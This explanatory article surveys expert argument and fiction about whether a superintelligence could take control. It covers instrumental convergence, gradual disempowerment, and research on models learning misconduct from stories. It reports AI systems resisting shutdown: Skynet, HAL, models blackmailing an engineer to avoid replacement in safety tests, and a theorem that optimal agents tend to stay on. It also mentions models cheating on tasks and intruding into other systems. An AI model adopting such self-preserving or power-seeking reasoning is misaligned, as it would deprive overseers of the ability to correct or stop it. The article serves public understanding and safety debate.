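# Could a Superintelligence Take Control? The Scenario in Fiction and in Expert Debate

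## What does it mean for a superintelligence to take control?

A superintelligence is a hypothetical intellect far more capable than any human being. Since the middle of the twentieth century, mathematicians, philosophers and computer scientists have asked whether people could build one and whether they would still run their own affairs afterwards. Novelists and film-makers asked these questions earlier and supplied the images that most people know. Researchers usually describe a less theatrical scenario, in which an AI system whose goals differ from what its developers intended gains so much power over computer networks, economies and governments that people can no longer correct it or switch it off. Some experts think this could happen within their own lifetimes. Others expect that AI will never acquire the necessary abilities, or that people would catch dangerous behaviour in time. They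 disagree about facts and forecasts, but they also often use one word for several different outcomes, so this section begins by defining the terms.

### The basic terms

The usual definition of superintelligence comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose 2014 book *Superintelligence* applied the word to any "intellect that greatly exceeds the cognitive performance of humans" in "virtually all domains ...". A chess program that beats every grandmaster doesn't qualify, because it does only one thing, and neither does a system that merely matches a good professional in every field. The definition concerns only performance, so a system could meet it without being conscious. Words such as "goal" and "seek", which are common in writing on this subject, describe the outcomes a system's behaviour tends towards and don't imply that it has feelings.

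Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is a lower bar than superintelligence. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a scientific assessment guided by more than 100 experts, defines it as a hypothetical system at least as good as people at all or almost all cognitive tasks. Read literally, that definition includes superintelligence, but most writers use AGI to mean a system roughly as capable as people.

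Takeover scenarios nearly always concern agents, which are AI systems that pursue a goal by taking actions over many steps. A system that compares fares to Lisbon, pays for a ticket and rebooks when the airline cancels is acting as an agent, while a chatbot that lists the flights is answering a question. A system that just answers questions can still do harm, but only through the people who read its answers.

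Alignment means making an AI system's goals and behavior match what its developers, its users or society intend. Those groups may want different things, so a system can be aligned with its owner and still be dangerous to everyone else. A system can also be misaligned without any malice. *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an experiment in which researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that always lay in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot. Training had rewarded getting the coin and going to that spot equally, and the agent had learned to go to the spot.

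In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, Carlsmith (2021) uses the philosopher Toby Ord's definition of an existential catastrophe as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. Human extinction is the clearest example, but a future in which billions of people survive and permanently lose influence over what happens to them could also qualify.

### Takeover, loss of control, handover and extinction

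In a takeover, an AI system gains decisive power over human affairs against people's will. This need not lead to extinction. For example, a system could gain control of the world's data centres, payment networks and automated weapons, and then leave people fed, housed and unharmed but give them no say over anything that affected its goals.

Loss of control means that people can no longer correct, restrain or stop AI systems, whether this happens suddenly or gradually. A takeover is one way this could happen. *International AI Safety Report 2026* distinguishes active loss of control, in which AI systems undermine human oversight, from passive loss of control, in which people come to rely on AI so heavily that their own authority weakens.

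*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) gives the fullest account of how the slow version might happen. Kulveit and colleagues argue that economies and states serve people fairly well at present partly because they need people. They put labour's share of American output at around 60% and consumer spending at around 70%, and most consumers have money to spend because they work. If firms replace their staff with AI, that income shrinks, and a government funded by taxes on AI profits has less reason to listen to its citizens. None of this requires an AI system to seek power. In the milder variant, which they call relative disempowerment, people live comfortably on dividends or a basic income, and may be richer than before, while AI systems make more and more of the economic decisions. Eventually, almost all economic activity serves purposes that people neither chose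 nor understand.

*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of two accounts of gradual loss of control, points out that such scenarios assume technical progress in AI continues without interruption while human influence declines. That is a fair point, though a sudden takeover by a superintelligence also requires AI to keep improving for some time.

A handover differs from both because people knowingly give AI systems authority over important decisions. A country might vote to let an AI system set its taxes and interest rates, find that it does this better than ministers did, and keep the arrangement for a century. Nobody has died or seized anything. Whether the citizens have lost control depends on whether they could still vote to end the arrangement. Carlsmith separates this case from his main worry, which is disempowerment that AI systems impose, and he does not assume that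 people should always hold on to power.

The other three outcomes are arrangements of power, and any of them could lead to human extinction. A system that had taken over might use up the land and energy that people need to live. Kulveit and colleagues think gradual disempowerment could also end in extinction, once AI systems put necessities to more profitable use and people can no longer afford them. Extinction could happen even without an AI system in charge, if people used AI to design a disease and released it.

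The disease is an example of a different danger, in which people use AI against other people. *New warnings about the risks of AI to humanity* (Veiga, 2026), an Associated Press report, separates doomsday scenarios in which a self-improving superintelligence comes to control people from those in which a rogue state or criminal group uses AI to cause the catastrophe. The same distinction applies to seizures of power. If a general overthrows a government with obedient drones and surveillance software, the general has carried out a coup, and the AI has done what its user intended. Making AI more obedient would help prevent a takeover by the system but might make the general's coup easier. The two categories can overlap, because someone could deliberately build or instruct a system to escape human control, out of malice or a belief that people should have less control.

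### From Turing to Bostrom

Alan Turing, the British mathematician and a founder of computer science, predicted in 1951 that machines would eventually take control from people. The Victorian novelist Samuel Butler had already imagined machines coming to dominate mankind, and the American mathematician Norbert Wiener discussed the question with Butler in mind in a lecture in December 1959.

In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, Wiener (1960) disputed the belief that machines must always remain subject to people because nothing comes out of them except what people have put in. His counterexample was a checkers program that adjusted its strategy from the record of past games and, after 10 to 20 hours of play and training, could beat the person who had programmed it. Wiener's fear rested on machines being faster than people, not on their being cleverer overall. He argued that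 an operator who cannot follow what a machine is doing lacks the information to intervene, and so "we may not know, until too late, when to turn it off".

In Wiener's 1960 paper, the objectives that go wrong are ones that people supplied, although Veiga summarises him as warning that intelligent machines would pursue their own. A bottle factory programmed for maximum output bankrupts its owner by making bottles that can't be sold. Another machine is trained on a war game whose rules leave out something the country values, and it wins on points but sacrifices national survival. Wiener argued that before starting a machine that nobody can stop in time, people should make quite sure that its purpose is the one they really want.

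In 1965 the statistician I. J. Good proposed an "ultraintelligent machine" that would far surpass the intellectual activities of even the cleverest person. Since designing machines is one of those activities, it could design even better machines. Good concluded that it would be the last invention people need ever make, provided that it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Still, the abstract of *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965) begins with the claim that human survival depends on building such a machine early. Good also thought it more probable than not that one would exist by the end of the century.

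In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, presented at a symposium that NASA co-sponsored, the mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge (1993) objected to Good's condition, arguing that such a machine would no more be humanity's tool than people are the tools of rabbits. He expected the technical means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years, and said he would be surprised if the event came before 2005 or after 2030. He called it the Singularity, a point past which existing ways of predicting the future stop working. He thought laws against it would fail because each advance in automation brings such an economic and military advantage that a ban only ensures that someone else gets there first. Vinge listed physical extinction among the possible results but said it might not be the scariest, and asked his audience to consider the different ways people treat animals.

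Bostrom's *Superintelligence* turned these scattered warnings into a field of study with its own vocabulary. He too used an animal comparison, saying that the fate of gorillas now depends more on people than on gorillas, and that the fate of people might come to depend on a machine in the same way. But people would build the superintelligence, whereas gorillas had no part in designing humans. People therefore have the first move, and the book is largely about whether that advantage is enough to keep control.

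For some years after 2014, mostly specialists discussed this question. As late as February 2026, *International AI Safety Report 2026* judged that agents still reliably failed at longer tasks and that no system had the abilities a loss of control would require. The point about longer tasks was soon out of date. As of December 2026, the leading systems often finish programming jobs that would take a skilled person a day or more, and they do a growing share of the research at the companies that build them, though none meets Bostrom's definition. The question reached front pages in July 2026, when OpenAI and Anthropic, two leading developers, each reported that their models had broken into other organisations' computer systems during tests. As some observers pointed out to Veiga's readers, people had switched off some of the safeguards in those cases. Even so, by September Anthropic's chief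 executive was calling for the industry to slow down.

### The argument in four steps

Stripped of its history, the case for taking a takeover seriously is a chain of four claims.

1. **People can build such a system.** Nothing in physics or engineering keeps machine intelligence at or below the human level, and developers will get well past it.
2. **It would have reason to seek power.** Whatever the system's goal, resources and freedom from interference would help to achieve it.
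3. **It could get power.** Superior intelligence would translate into control over money, machines, institutions or people.
4. **People would fail to prevent it.** They would not align the system properly beforehand, and would not notice and stop it afterwards.

Carlsmith gives a more detailed version of the argument, with six premises and a deadline of 2070. Two of his premises are not in the short chain. One is that there will be strong incentives to build and deploy powerful agents, which would explain why anyone would switch on something so risky. The other is that the permanent disempowerment of humanity would be an existential catastrophe. This is a value judgement, so someone could accept every factual claim in the argument and still dispute it.

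Carlsmith's argument also requires less capable systems than the word "superintelligence" suggests. They need only outperform the best people at some tasks that confer power, such as scientific research, military strategy or persuasion, and be able to make plans and understand how gaining power would affect them. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) pairs this understanding of power with a narrower requirement that researchers can look for in existing systems, namely whether a system recognizes that it is an AI and whether it can tell if it is in training or in use.

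Each claim in the chain presupposes the ones before it, so the probability of the whole is a product:

P(takeover) = P(1) × P(2 given 1) × P(3 given 1 and 2) × P(4 given 1, 2 and 3)

Someone who gives each step an 80% chance arrives at an overall probability of about 41%, while someone who gives each step 50% arrives at about 6%. These figures are only illustrative, but they show how moderate disagreement at every step can lead to very different totals, and why a critic only has to show that one step is unlikely.

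The product, however, covers only this route. Kulveit and colleagues don't need the second claim, since in their account firms and governments hand over influence for ordinary competitive reasons and no AI system has to seek it. Showing that AI would have no drive for power would therefore answer Carlsmith but not Kulveit and colleagues. Their argument depends even more on the fourth claim, because a slow decline gives people decades to notice and object. They reply that the defences would weaken together. Companies that profit from replacing workers would spend some of the profit on shaping policy and public opinion, both of which people would need in order to resist.

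## How has fiction imagined machines taking control?

Long before anyone could build a computer, writers imagined both machines violently seizing power and humans slowly losing influence. Their stories differ most in how machines gain control. In some, the machines revolt. In others, people come to depend on machines or accept the rule of kindly ones. In a few, people deliberately put a machine in charge of weapons or a spacecraft and can't reverse the decision.

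### Rebellion

The word "robot" comes from *R.U.R.*, a story about a robot takeover that the Czech writer Karel Čapek published in 1920. The company Rossum's Universal Robots makes artificial workers out of synthetic flesh and sells them all over the world. Robots take over nearly all labour, governments buy them as soldiers, and people stop having children. One of the company's scientists then alters some robots to be more like humans, and these lead a revolt because they want to be masters instead of servants. By then robots vastly outnumber people, and the company's managers, sheltering behind an electric fence, can only delay defeat. The robots kill everyone except one builder, whom they spare because he works with his hands as they do. Afterwards they learn that someone has burned the only instructions for making more robots.

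James Cameron's *The Terminator* (1984) and its sequels tell the modern version of this story. According to *Terminator 2* (1991), the American military gives control of its nuclear forces to Skynet, a computer network that learns rapidly and becomes aware of itself. When its frightened operators try to switch it off, Skynet fires missiles at Russia to save itself, knowing that the Russian counterattack will kill its enemies at home. The operators can't stop it because it already controls the weapons. The survivors fight its robots for decades and eventually win.

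### Dependence

In Samuel Butler's novel *Erewhon* (1872), a traveller finds a country that has destroyed its machines, and reads the book that persuaded its people to do so. The book's author argues that machines are evolving far faster than animals ever did. People fuel, repair and improve them because every owner gains by it, so the machines need no desires of their own. He also argues that people can't give machines up, because humanity would be extinct in six weeks without them and the knowledge of how to make them. The Erewhonians nevertheless scrap every invention of the previous 271 years, and the dispute leads to a civil war.

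In E. M. Forster's "The Machine Stops" (1909), people fail to act before the machine they depend on breaks down. They live alone in underground rooms, where one worldwide Machine supplies food, air, music and conversation by screen. The Machine doesn't seek power, although its repair equipment does drag a young man back from a forbidden trip to the surface. People begin to worship it. No one opposes their authority over the Machine, but they no longer know enough to exercise it. Each engineer understands only one part, so when the music falters and the air turns foul, the committee that receives complaints can do nothing. People get used to each new defect until the Machine stops and they die.

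### Benevolent rule

In Jack Williamson's "With Folded Hands" (1947), machines do exactly what their inventor told them to. Underhill, who sells household robots in a small town, soon goes out of business when a new competitor arrives with sleek black humanoids that work free of charge for anyone who signs over their property. A single computer on a distant planet operates all the humanoids under a Prime Directive, "to serve and obey, and guard men from harm".

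Almost everything people enjoy carries some risk, so the humanoids' duty to guard people overrides their duty to obey them. They won't let Underhill's wife cook, because kitchens contain knives and hot stoves. They also stop driving, dangerous sports and most scientific research. Underhill's daughter gives up the violin because she'll never play as well as the humanoids do. They give unhappy people a drug, and if it fails, they operate on the brain.

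Underhill's lodger, Sledge, turns out to have invented the humanoids. He had seen his own discoveries used in a terrible war and wanted to prevent another. Because he distrusted people, he made sure that nobody could tamper with the directive, and now he cannot change it either. The humanoids treat any attempt to change it as an attempt to expose people to harm. Working from Underhill's home, Sledge tries to destroy the central computer but fails. The humanoids remove what they call his delusions, and he wakes up cheerful and grateful. Underhill hurriedly assures them that he is happy too.

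The rulers in Isaac Asimov's "The Evitable Conflict" (1950) are much gentler. Four great computers, the Machines, plan the world economy, and a senior politician notices that they have begun to make small mistakes. The robot psychologist Susan Calvin works out that the mistakes are deliberate. Members of a society hostile to the Machines have been ignoring their instructions, so the Machines have allowed for this and made these people lose influential jobs, while doing them little other harm. Asimov's First Law of Robotics forbids a robot to harm a human being. The Machines have extended it to humanity as a whole and concluded that they must protect themselves first, because humanity needs them. People can't stop them because no one can tell a real mistake from a deliberate one. The politician finds this horrible, but Calvin thinks it may be wonderful. People in the AI industry now have the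 same disagreement about real AI.

### Delegated defence and conflicting orders

In *Colossus* (1966), by the British novelist D. F. Jones, the American government gives control of its nuclear arsenal to a computer on the grounds that a computer won't panic or lose its temper. The engineers seal Colossus off with its own power supply and defences, so that no enemy, traitor or nervous president can weaken the deterrent by interfering with it or switching it off. Colossus soon detects a Soviet counterpart, Guardian, and asks to be connected to it. The two computers begin with elementary arithmetic and quickly reach mathematics that no human knows. When the alarmed governments cut the connection, the computers fire missiles until it is restored.

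From then on the two machines act as one. Colossus constantly watches its designer, Charles Forbin, who gets some privacy only by convincing it that he needs nights alone with a mistress, who is really a colleague carrying messages. The conspirators try to disarm the missiles under cover of routine maintenance. In the 1970 film, *Colossus: The Forbin Project*, Colossus lets them go ahead and then detonates two warheads in their silos. It offers humanity a choice between a prosperous peace and "the peace of unburied dead". It is still pursuing the goal its designers gave it, to prevent war.

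HAL 9000, the computer that runs a spaceship in *2001: A Space Odyssey* (1968), has conflicting orders. Arthur C. Clarke's novel explains the conflict more fully than Stanley Kubrick's film does. HAL's designers built it to report information accurately, but its superiors then ordered it to hide the mission's purpose from the two astronauts who are awake. Under this strain it makes a mistake, the astronauts discuss disconnecting it, and it kills to stop them. HAL nearly succeeds because it controls the doors, the air and the sleeping crew's life support. One astronaut gets back in through an emergency airlock and removes HAL's memory by hand, which he can do only because all of HAL is on board. *Claude is HAL* compares the plot with safety tests in which AI models facing replacement could blackmail an executive or cancel the emergency alert that would save his life.

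### How the stories compare with expert scenarios

Films tend to show a hostile machine and a long war. Researchers who take a takeover seriously mostly describe a system that is indifferent to people and takes control too quickly for a war, or without anyone noticing. The physicist Stephen Hawking said that "the real risk with AI isn't malice but competence", and compared humanity to an anthill in a valley that engineers are about to flood for a hydroelectric scheme, though they have nothing against ants.

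A superintelligence that was indifferent to people would make a poor subject for a film. Bostrom wrote in 2002 that people have a "good-story bias", which leads them to judge a future more probable if it resembles the plots they know. He noted that hardly any film shows humanity dying out suddenly, without warning and without a successor. Weston (2026), in *Hatred Is Still Attention*, adds that hostile machines flatter the audience, since an enemy that hunts people must think they matter. A long war also gives the heroes something to do, but a superintelligence that wanted people out of the way would have little reason to build humanoid soldiers and fight for thirty years.

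Science fiction seems less preoccupied with malice than its best-known films suggest. *SciFi-Benchmark* (Sermanet, Majumdar and Sindhwani, 2025) used a language model to recall decisions by AI systems and robots in 824 works, including films, television, novels and 95 scientific books, and to label the causes of the bad decisions. The most common cause was misinterpreted instructions, at 14.8%, just ahead of utilitarian calculation, in which the machine sacrificed some people for a greater total good. Conflicting goals made up 11.9%, self-preservation 5.1% and strategic advantage 0.3%. These figures are rough because the researchers relied on the model's memory rather than the works themselves. For example, the model described Skynet as launching its missiles to preserve the planet, when in the film it does so to preserve itself. Such errors would make fictional machines seem better-intentioned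 than they are.

The older stories come closest to expert argument. "With Folded Hands" and *Colossus* both describe what Wiener warned of in 1960, a machine that people can't stop and whose purpose is not quite the one they really want. In both, the designers deliberately make the machine impossible to correct, for sensible reasons. Asimov's Machines protect themselves because they can't serve humanity if they no longer exist. This is close to what researchers now call instrumental convergence, the claim that agents with very different goals have reason to seek the same means. Butler and Forster anticipate the account by Kulveit and colleagues, in which nobody seizes power and people hand over one function after another because each step is convenient.

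Still, Williamson and Jones assume that someone writes down the machine's purpose and the machine follows it exactly as written. Developers train present-day systems on examples and rewards, and a system may learn a goal that nobody wrote, as the coin-collecting agent in the previous section did. A better-worded Prime Directive might have saved Underhill's town, but better wording wouldn't have corrected the agent's goal.

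Sermanet and colleagues also used their collection to test Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro. They took 51 dilemmas from six works, including *R.U.R.*, *2001* and *The Terminator*, and asked three people which of the possible actions were acceptable. They counted only the answers on which all three agreed. The fictional machines' decisions matched human judgement 21.2% of the time, while the model's judgements did so 79.4% of the time. Adding a list of rules to the prompt raised the model's score to as high as 95.8%, which it reached with a revised version of Asimov's Three Laws, the rules whose failures supplied many of his plots. When the researchers told the model to swap good and bad, it scored 23.3% without rules and 92.3% with a list of 128 rules drawn from science fiction.

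Sermanet and colleagues infer that a superintelligence is unlikely to ruin the world through a silly misreading of its instructions, because a machine clever enough to be dangerous would also understand what people meant. This has some force as an objection to the plot of "With Folded Hands", but less against the experts, who mostly worry about a system that understands what people want and pursues something else. A test that asks a model to label answers as good or bad measures its understanding, but can't show what it would do if it controlled missiles.

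### Effects on public and expert opinion

Stephen Cave and Kanta Dihal, who led research on AI narratives at the University of Cambridge, surveyed 300 works of fiction and non-fiction for *Hopes and Fears for Intelligent Machines in Fiction and Reality* (2019). They identified four hopes, each with a matching fear. The hope of a much longer life goes with the fear of losing one's humanity, and the hope of freedom from work with the fear of becoming useless. People hope that machines will satisfy their desires but fear that they will then stop needing one another. Those who hope to use AI to dominate others fear an uprising. Cave and Dihal argue that each hope turns into its matching fear when people no longer believe they are in control.

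In the same year, they and Kate Coughlan published *Scary Robots*, a survey that put all eight ideas to a representative sample of the British public. Only two, that AI would make life easier and that it would extend life, excited more people than they worried. A quarter of respondents thought AI meant robots. The results fit the view that fiction shapes opinion, but they can't show how much of the worry came from films, how much came from the news, and how much people would have felt anyway.

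News reports often borrow the same characters. *Why SF hasn't prepared us to imagine machine learning* (2021) argues that coverage invites readers to picture either a helpful servant or an antagonist like HAL, and so misses uses such as protein folding research, where people explore possibilities with a model that isn't an agent. True events can also become more like fiction when they are retold. The historian Yuval Noah Harari told television audiences that GPT-4, an OpenAI model, had hired a human worker to solve a visual puzzle for it and had lied about being a robot. Quanta Magazine's *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI?* (2026) checked the transcripts of the experiment and judged his version "wildly misleading".

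Experts have read these stories and helped create some of them. When Turing predicted in 1951 that machines would take control, he cited *Erewhon*. Good advised Kubrick on *2001*, and Vinge both lectured on superhuman intelligence and wrote novels about it. Scientific and fictional accounts have therefore never been independent, so their agreement on a point is weaker evidence than agreement between independent sources would be.

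### Do AI models learn misconduct from stories about AI?

A newer claim is that these stories influence the machines themselves. Language models, the systems behind chatbots, first learn to predict the next word across enormous quantities of text, a stage called pretraining, before developers train them to behave as helpful assistants. The pretraining text includes plots about murderous computers and a growing body of research on how AI might deceive people. In March 2025 Alexander Turner, a researcher at Google DeepMind, suggested in *Self-fulfilling misalignment data might be poisoning our AI* that models might learn from such material to behave as it describes. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has voiced a similar worry. *Anthropic’s focus on hyperstition*, whose title refers to fictions that make themselves come true, quotes him on power-hungry personalities "emerging from fiction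 or pre-training".

A 2025 Anthropic experiment showed that a model can pick up bad behaviour from reading about an AI that behaves badly, though the texts were invented articles rather than science fiction. AI Futures Project's *We aren't worried about misalignment as self-fulfilling prophecy* describes how Anthropic trained versions of its AI model, Claude, on two sets of these articles. In one set Claude never cheated on its tasks, and in the other it cheated constantly. On a difficult task where cheating was tempting, the version that had read about a cheating Claude cheated more. Even simple post-training on behaviour removed most of the difference. Something similar happened by accident with Claude 4, again without science fiction. Transformer's *Why AI reading science fiction could be a problem* reports that during training, the model sometimes adopted the persona of a deceptive AI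 from one of Anthropic's own papers, probably because it had trained on the published transcripts.

*Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) was the first controlled study of the question at the pretraining stage. The researchers trained four small models from scratch on about 550 billion tokens (words or fragments of words) and varied only the text about AI. One model read ordinary web text. Another read a version with most discussion of AI filtered out, including mentions of HAL. The other two read ordinary text plus about 1% synthetic documents about AI systems in high-stakes situations. In one model's documents the AI systems behaved badly, and in the other's they behaved well. The researchers then gave each model thousands of questions, each describing a scenario and two possible actions, one aligned and one misaligned. The second column below covers questions that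 had matching synthetic documents, and the third covers questions that did not.

| Text about AI in the training data | Misaligned choices, matching documents | Misaligned choices, no matching documents |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Most of it removed | 31% | 22% |
| Extra documents about AI behaving badly | 51% | 40% |
| Extra documents about AI behaving well | 9% | 6% |

The good examples had a much larger effect than the bad ones, and it lasted through post-training. After the same post-training, and when instructed to be helpful and harmless, the model trained with good examples chose the misaligned action 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the model trained on ordinary text. The bad examples had a small effect that didn't extend to new questions. After post-training, the model trained with them behaved better than the one trained on ordinary text, perhaps because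 bad conduct is easier to train out of a model that has been trained on many examples of it. Each question also had only two options, so guessing would produce a misaligned choice half the time, and a rate of 51% is weak evidence that a model has learned to act like a villain.

The study also provides little evidence about fiction in particular, because the filter removed research papers and news about AI along with the novels, and the synthetic documents imitated all of these. When Tice and colleagues tried stories alone, including a *Huckleberry Finn* with a steadfast AI companion, the results were far weaker than with the targeted documents. They suspect this is because too much of the text in stories is plot and scenery. In a related attempt, researchers trained a model on stories about angelic beings and then told the model that it was one. *Special Persona Training* describes the results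 as "mildly positive".

The claim reached the general public in May 2026 through Anthropic's work on blackmail. In tests the year before, models from several companies had sometimes blackmailed a fictional engineer to avoid being shut down. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, think that Claude's safety training, mostly ordinary chats, hadn't prepared it to act as an agent. In their view, it treated the prompt as the opening of a dramatic story and acted as pretraining had taught it to expect an AI to act, most likely from science fiction. In a related test, the model misbehaved considerably more when the AI in the scenario wasn't called Claude, which fits this explanation.

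To remedy this, Kutasov and colleagues trained models on documents about the principles Anthropic wants Claude to follow, together with stories about AI characters who behave admirably. The blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%, though none of the stories were specifically about blackmail. Adding about 12,000 stories to the documents cut misconduct by a factor of 1.3 to 3 compared with the documents alone.

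Reducing the blackmail through training doesn't show that science fiction caused it, however. Kutasov and colleagues didn't test whether removing science fiction from the pretraining text would stop it. In another of their experiments, training on a small set of chats in which Claude advises users on ethical dilemmas reduced misconduct across three tests from 22% to about 1%, without any stories.

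Much of the coverage lost this distinction. Anthropic wrote on X that it believed the source of the behavior was "internet text that portrays AI as evil and interested ...", as MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East reported in *Anthropic Traces Claude’s ‘Blackmail’ Behavior to Online AI Narratives*. Leistner's (2026) headline, *Anthropic says ‘evil AI’ stories were responsible for Claude’s blackmail attempts*, stated the link more firmly, and in October Silicon Canals (2026) published a correction for having presented science fiction as a proven cause. *Better Bedtime Stories for AI* (Finn, 2026) likens the problem to bad parenting, with models growing up on tales of killer robots, but this comparison assumes a link that nobody has yet demonstrated.

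Stories without any AI in them can have the same effect. *Story Imprinting* (2026) trained GPT-4.1 on 6,000 short stories about people who ask for and give advice. In 100 of them, the helpful adviser responds to an insult by giving subtly harmful advice in a friendly tone. Afterwards, the model gave harmful advice in 16% of conversations where the user insulted it and in none where the user stayed polite. A version trained only on harmless stories did so in 0.9% of the rude conversations. The model also picked up habits more readily from helpful, courteous characters than from dismissive ones. If the same holds for pretraining, the soft-spoken HAL may be a worse influence on models than the Terminator, and a model could have learned blackmail from thrillers about people.

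AI Futures Project, which wrote the takeover scenario *AI 2027* and so has an interest in the matter, argues that none of this should stop people from writing about dangerous AI. It says one more story would add very little to the training data, and companies can filter their data if they need to. More importantly, it thinks post-training shapes a model's values far more than pretraining does. For example, Claude was trained on text about the Terminator but mostly behaves like the polite assistant its developers trained it to be. The lasting effect of good examples in the study by Tice and colleagues is evidence against the strongest form of this view. But their post-training left out the long practice on hard problems that leading developers now use, and AI Futures Project expects that practice to matter most.

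Turner himself described the idea to Transformer as "pretty hypothetical", though he thinks the mechanism is probably real. He has noticed that the misconduct researchers observe in models closely resembles what earlier writers predicted. The predictions may have caused it, the writers may simply have been right, or researchers may find only what they already look for. A science-fiction writer who commented on Transformer's article preferred the second explanation. The writer argued that machines in stories resist being switched off because that is a reasonable thing to do for almost any goal, and that a real system could work this out without reading any fiction.

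## Why would a superintelligent system seek control?

The usual answer is that control would help a system achieve almost any goal, so a capable enough system would have reason to seek it even without malice or ambition. This is the second claim in the four-step argument for takeover. Steve Omohundro, an American computer scientist, gave the claim its modern form in his 2008 paper "The Basic AI Drives", and Bostrom and the computer scientist Stuart Russell developed it further.

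Omohundro argued that, without special precautions, even a chess-playing robot would resist being switched off, break into other computers to copy itself, and acquire resources without regard for anyone's safety. It would do so because it can't win games while switched off and can find better moves with more computing power. He called these tendencies "drives", meaning that they will appear unless designers counteract them, even if nobody builds them in.

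### Any goal with any level of intelligence

In a 2012 paper, "The Superintelligent Will", Bostrom split the argument into two theses. The orthogonality thesis is that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal, meaning a goal that a system pursues for its own sake. He uses "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends, and that skill works equally well for any end. Software that finds the quickest route to a hospital will also find the quickest route to a casino. The word "almost" allows for a few odd cases, such as a system that wouldn't stay intelligent for long because its goal was to be stupid.

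Bostrom's thesis is about which combinations of intelligence and goals are possible, not which are likely. It is meant to counter the assumption that a machine clever enough to be dangerous would also be wise enough to see that human lives matter. Some philosophers reject the thesis because they believe that moral truths exist and would motivate any fully rational being. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson objects to a more practical version, arguing that if intelligence and goodness were unrelated in practice, nobody could regard education as a means of moral improvement.

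Aaronson's objection is somewhat persuasive for language models, which learn from human writing, so their goals don't come from the whole range of possible goals. But education improves people who already care about others to some degree. Its effect on a system that doesn't is much less clear.

### The same means for different ends

In his instrumental convergence thesis, Bostrom listed five things that would help a system achieve almost any goal: survival, keeping its goals unchanged, greater intelligence, better technology and more resources.

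A system whose only goal is to eradicate malaria can't pursue that goal if someone switches it off. Russell's short version, which Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) repeat in *The Off-Switch Game*, is that "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". If someone gives the system a different goal, it will stop working on malaria, so the change would be a disaster by the standard of its present goal. Greater intelligence would help it design vaccines, and money and laboratories would help it make them. The same reasoning applies to a system meant to win at chess or raise a company's share price.

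Other considerations can outweigh these reasons, however. A robot that can fetch the coffee in two minutes gains almost nothing from first taking over the building, and the attempt might fail. A system has the most reason to seek power when its goal is open-ended or lies far in the future, or when it could seize power with little effort or risk. An argument for takeover therefore also needs a claim about what sort of goals advanced AI will have. In *The Problem* (2024), MIRI, a nonprofit that campaigns for strict limits on AI development, says it expects a superintelligence to be strongly goal-oriented and to pursue the wrong goals. It concludes that human extinction is the expected result of building one with anything like present methods.

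### Paperclips and the problem of the wrong goal

If developers could give a system exactly the goal they intended, instrumental convergence would be much less alarming, because the system would seek power only in ways they approved of. Russell thinks specifying such a goal is extremely hard, and compares the problem to the story of King Midas, who wished for everything he touched to turn to gold and got what he asked for. People care about many things, and any objective they write down includes only some of them. Russell pointed out in 2014 that a system optimising such an objective will often push everything left out to an extreme if that achieves even slightly more of what is included. A self-driving car whose only objective was to minimise journey time would drive at a lethal speed, because its objective didn't include safety.

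Bostrom's best-known illustration, which he first published in 2003, is an AI that makes paperclips. In the version in *Superintelligence*, a factory's owners give an AI the goal of making as many paperclips as possible. The AI becomes superintelligent and turns first the Earth and then much of the observable universe into paperclips. People die because they are made of useful atoms and might try to stop it. The AI understands that nobody wanted this, but its goal is to make paperclips, not to do what its owners wanted.

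Bostrom chose a harmless goal, making paperclips, to show that a catastrophe requires neither a malicious goal nor a stupid machine. He didn't mean the example as a forecast. It also shows why the obvious fixes may fail. Suppose the owners ask for exactly one million paperclips. The AI makes them, but it can never be certain that it counted correctly. If it has no other goal, it has reason to keep counting and to build better instruments for doing so, because each check slightly raises the probability that it has succeeded and sacrifices nothing it values.

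In the factory story, people state the wrong goal. An agent can also learn the wrong goal when its developers reward the right thing, as happened with the coin-collecting agent described earlier. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, worries more about this second problem. He thinks training will leave a superintelligence with goals so strange that its ideal world would look as pointless to people as a universe of paperclips.

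Yudkowsky and his colleague Nate Soares argue in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that such goals would be fatal. Carlsmith (2025) replies in *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* that a system with alien motivations could still follow instructions safely in the situations that matter. Similarly, an employer needs an accountant who won't steal when given the chance, even if the accountant doesn't share all of the firm's values. Achieving this kind of safety is much easier than copying human values perfectly, but developers still have to do it, and they can't easily test the situation that matters most, when a system has a real opportunity to seize power.

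### A theorem about keeping options open

*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) gives a mathematical proof of a version of the claim that most goals favour power. Its lead author, Alexander Turner, later suggested that models might learn misconduct from stories about AI.

A small case contains the main idea. An agent can allow its operators to switch it off, which leads to a single outcome, or it can stay on, in which case it can reach any one of three other outcomes. The agent's goal gives each of the four outcomes a value. Suppose we know nothing about the goal, and treat the four values as independent random draws from the same continuous distribution, so that ties don't occur. Each outcome then has a one in four chance of being the best. Staying on is the right choice whenever the best outcome is one of the three that require it, so it is right three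 times in four:

P(staying on is best) = 3 / (3 + 1) = 75%

If an agent could reach 99 outcomes by staying on and only one by shutting down, and each was equally likely to be the best for its goal, staying on would be the better choice 99% of the time. Shutdown is usually the worse choice because it leaves only one outcome, which is unlikely to be the best. The calculation does not assume fear or a survival instinct.

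The theorems hold even if the values are not drawn at random. Any four different values, say 1, 2, 3 and 4, can be assigned to the four outcomes in 24 ways. Shutdown gets the 4 in six of these, and staying on is best in the other 18. Turner and colleagues prove that in a wide class of environments, whatever the starting values, at least as many of their rearrangements favour the side with more options as favour the other.

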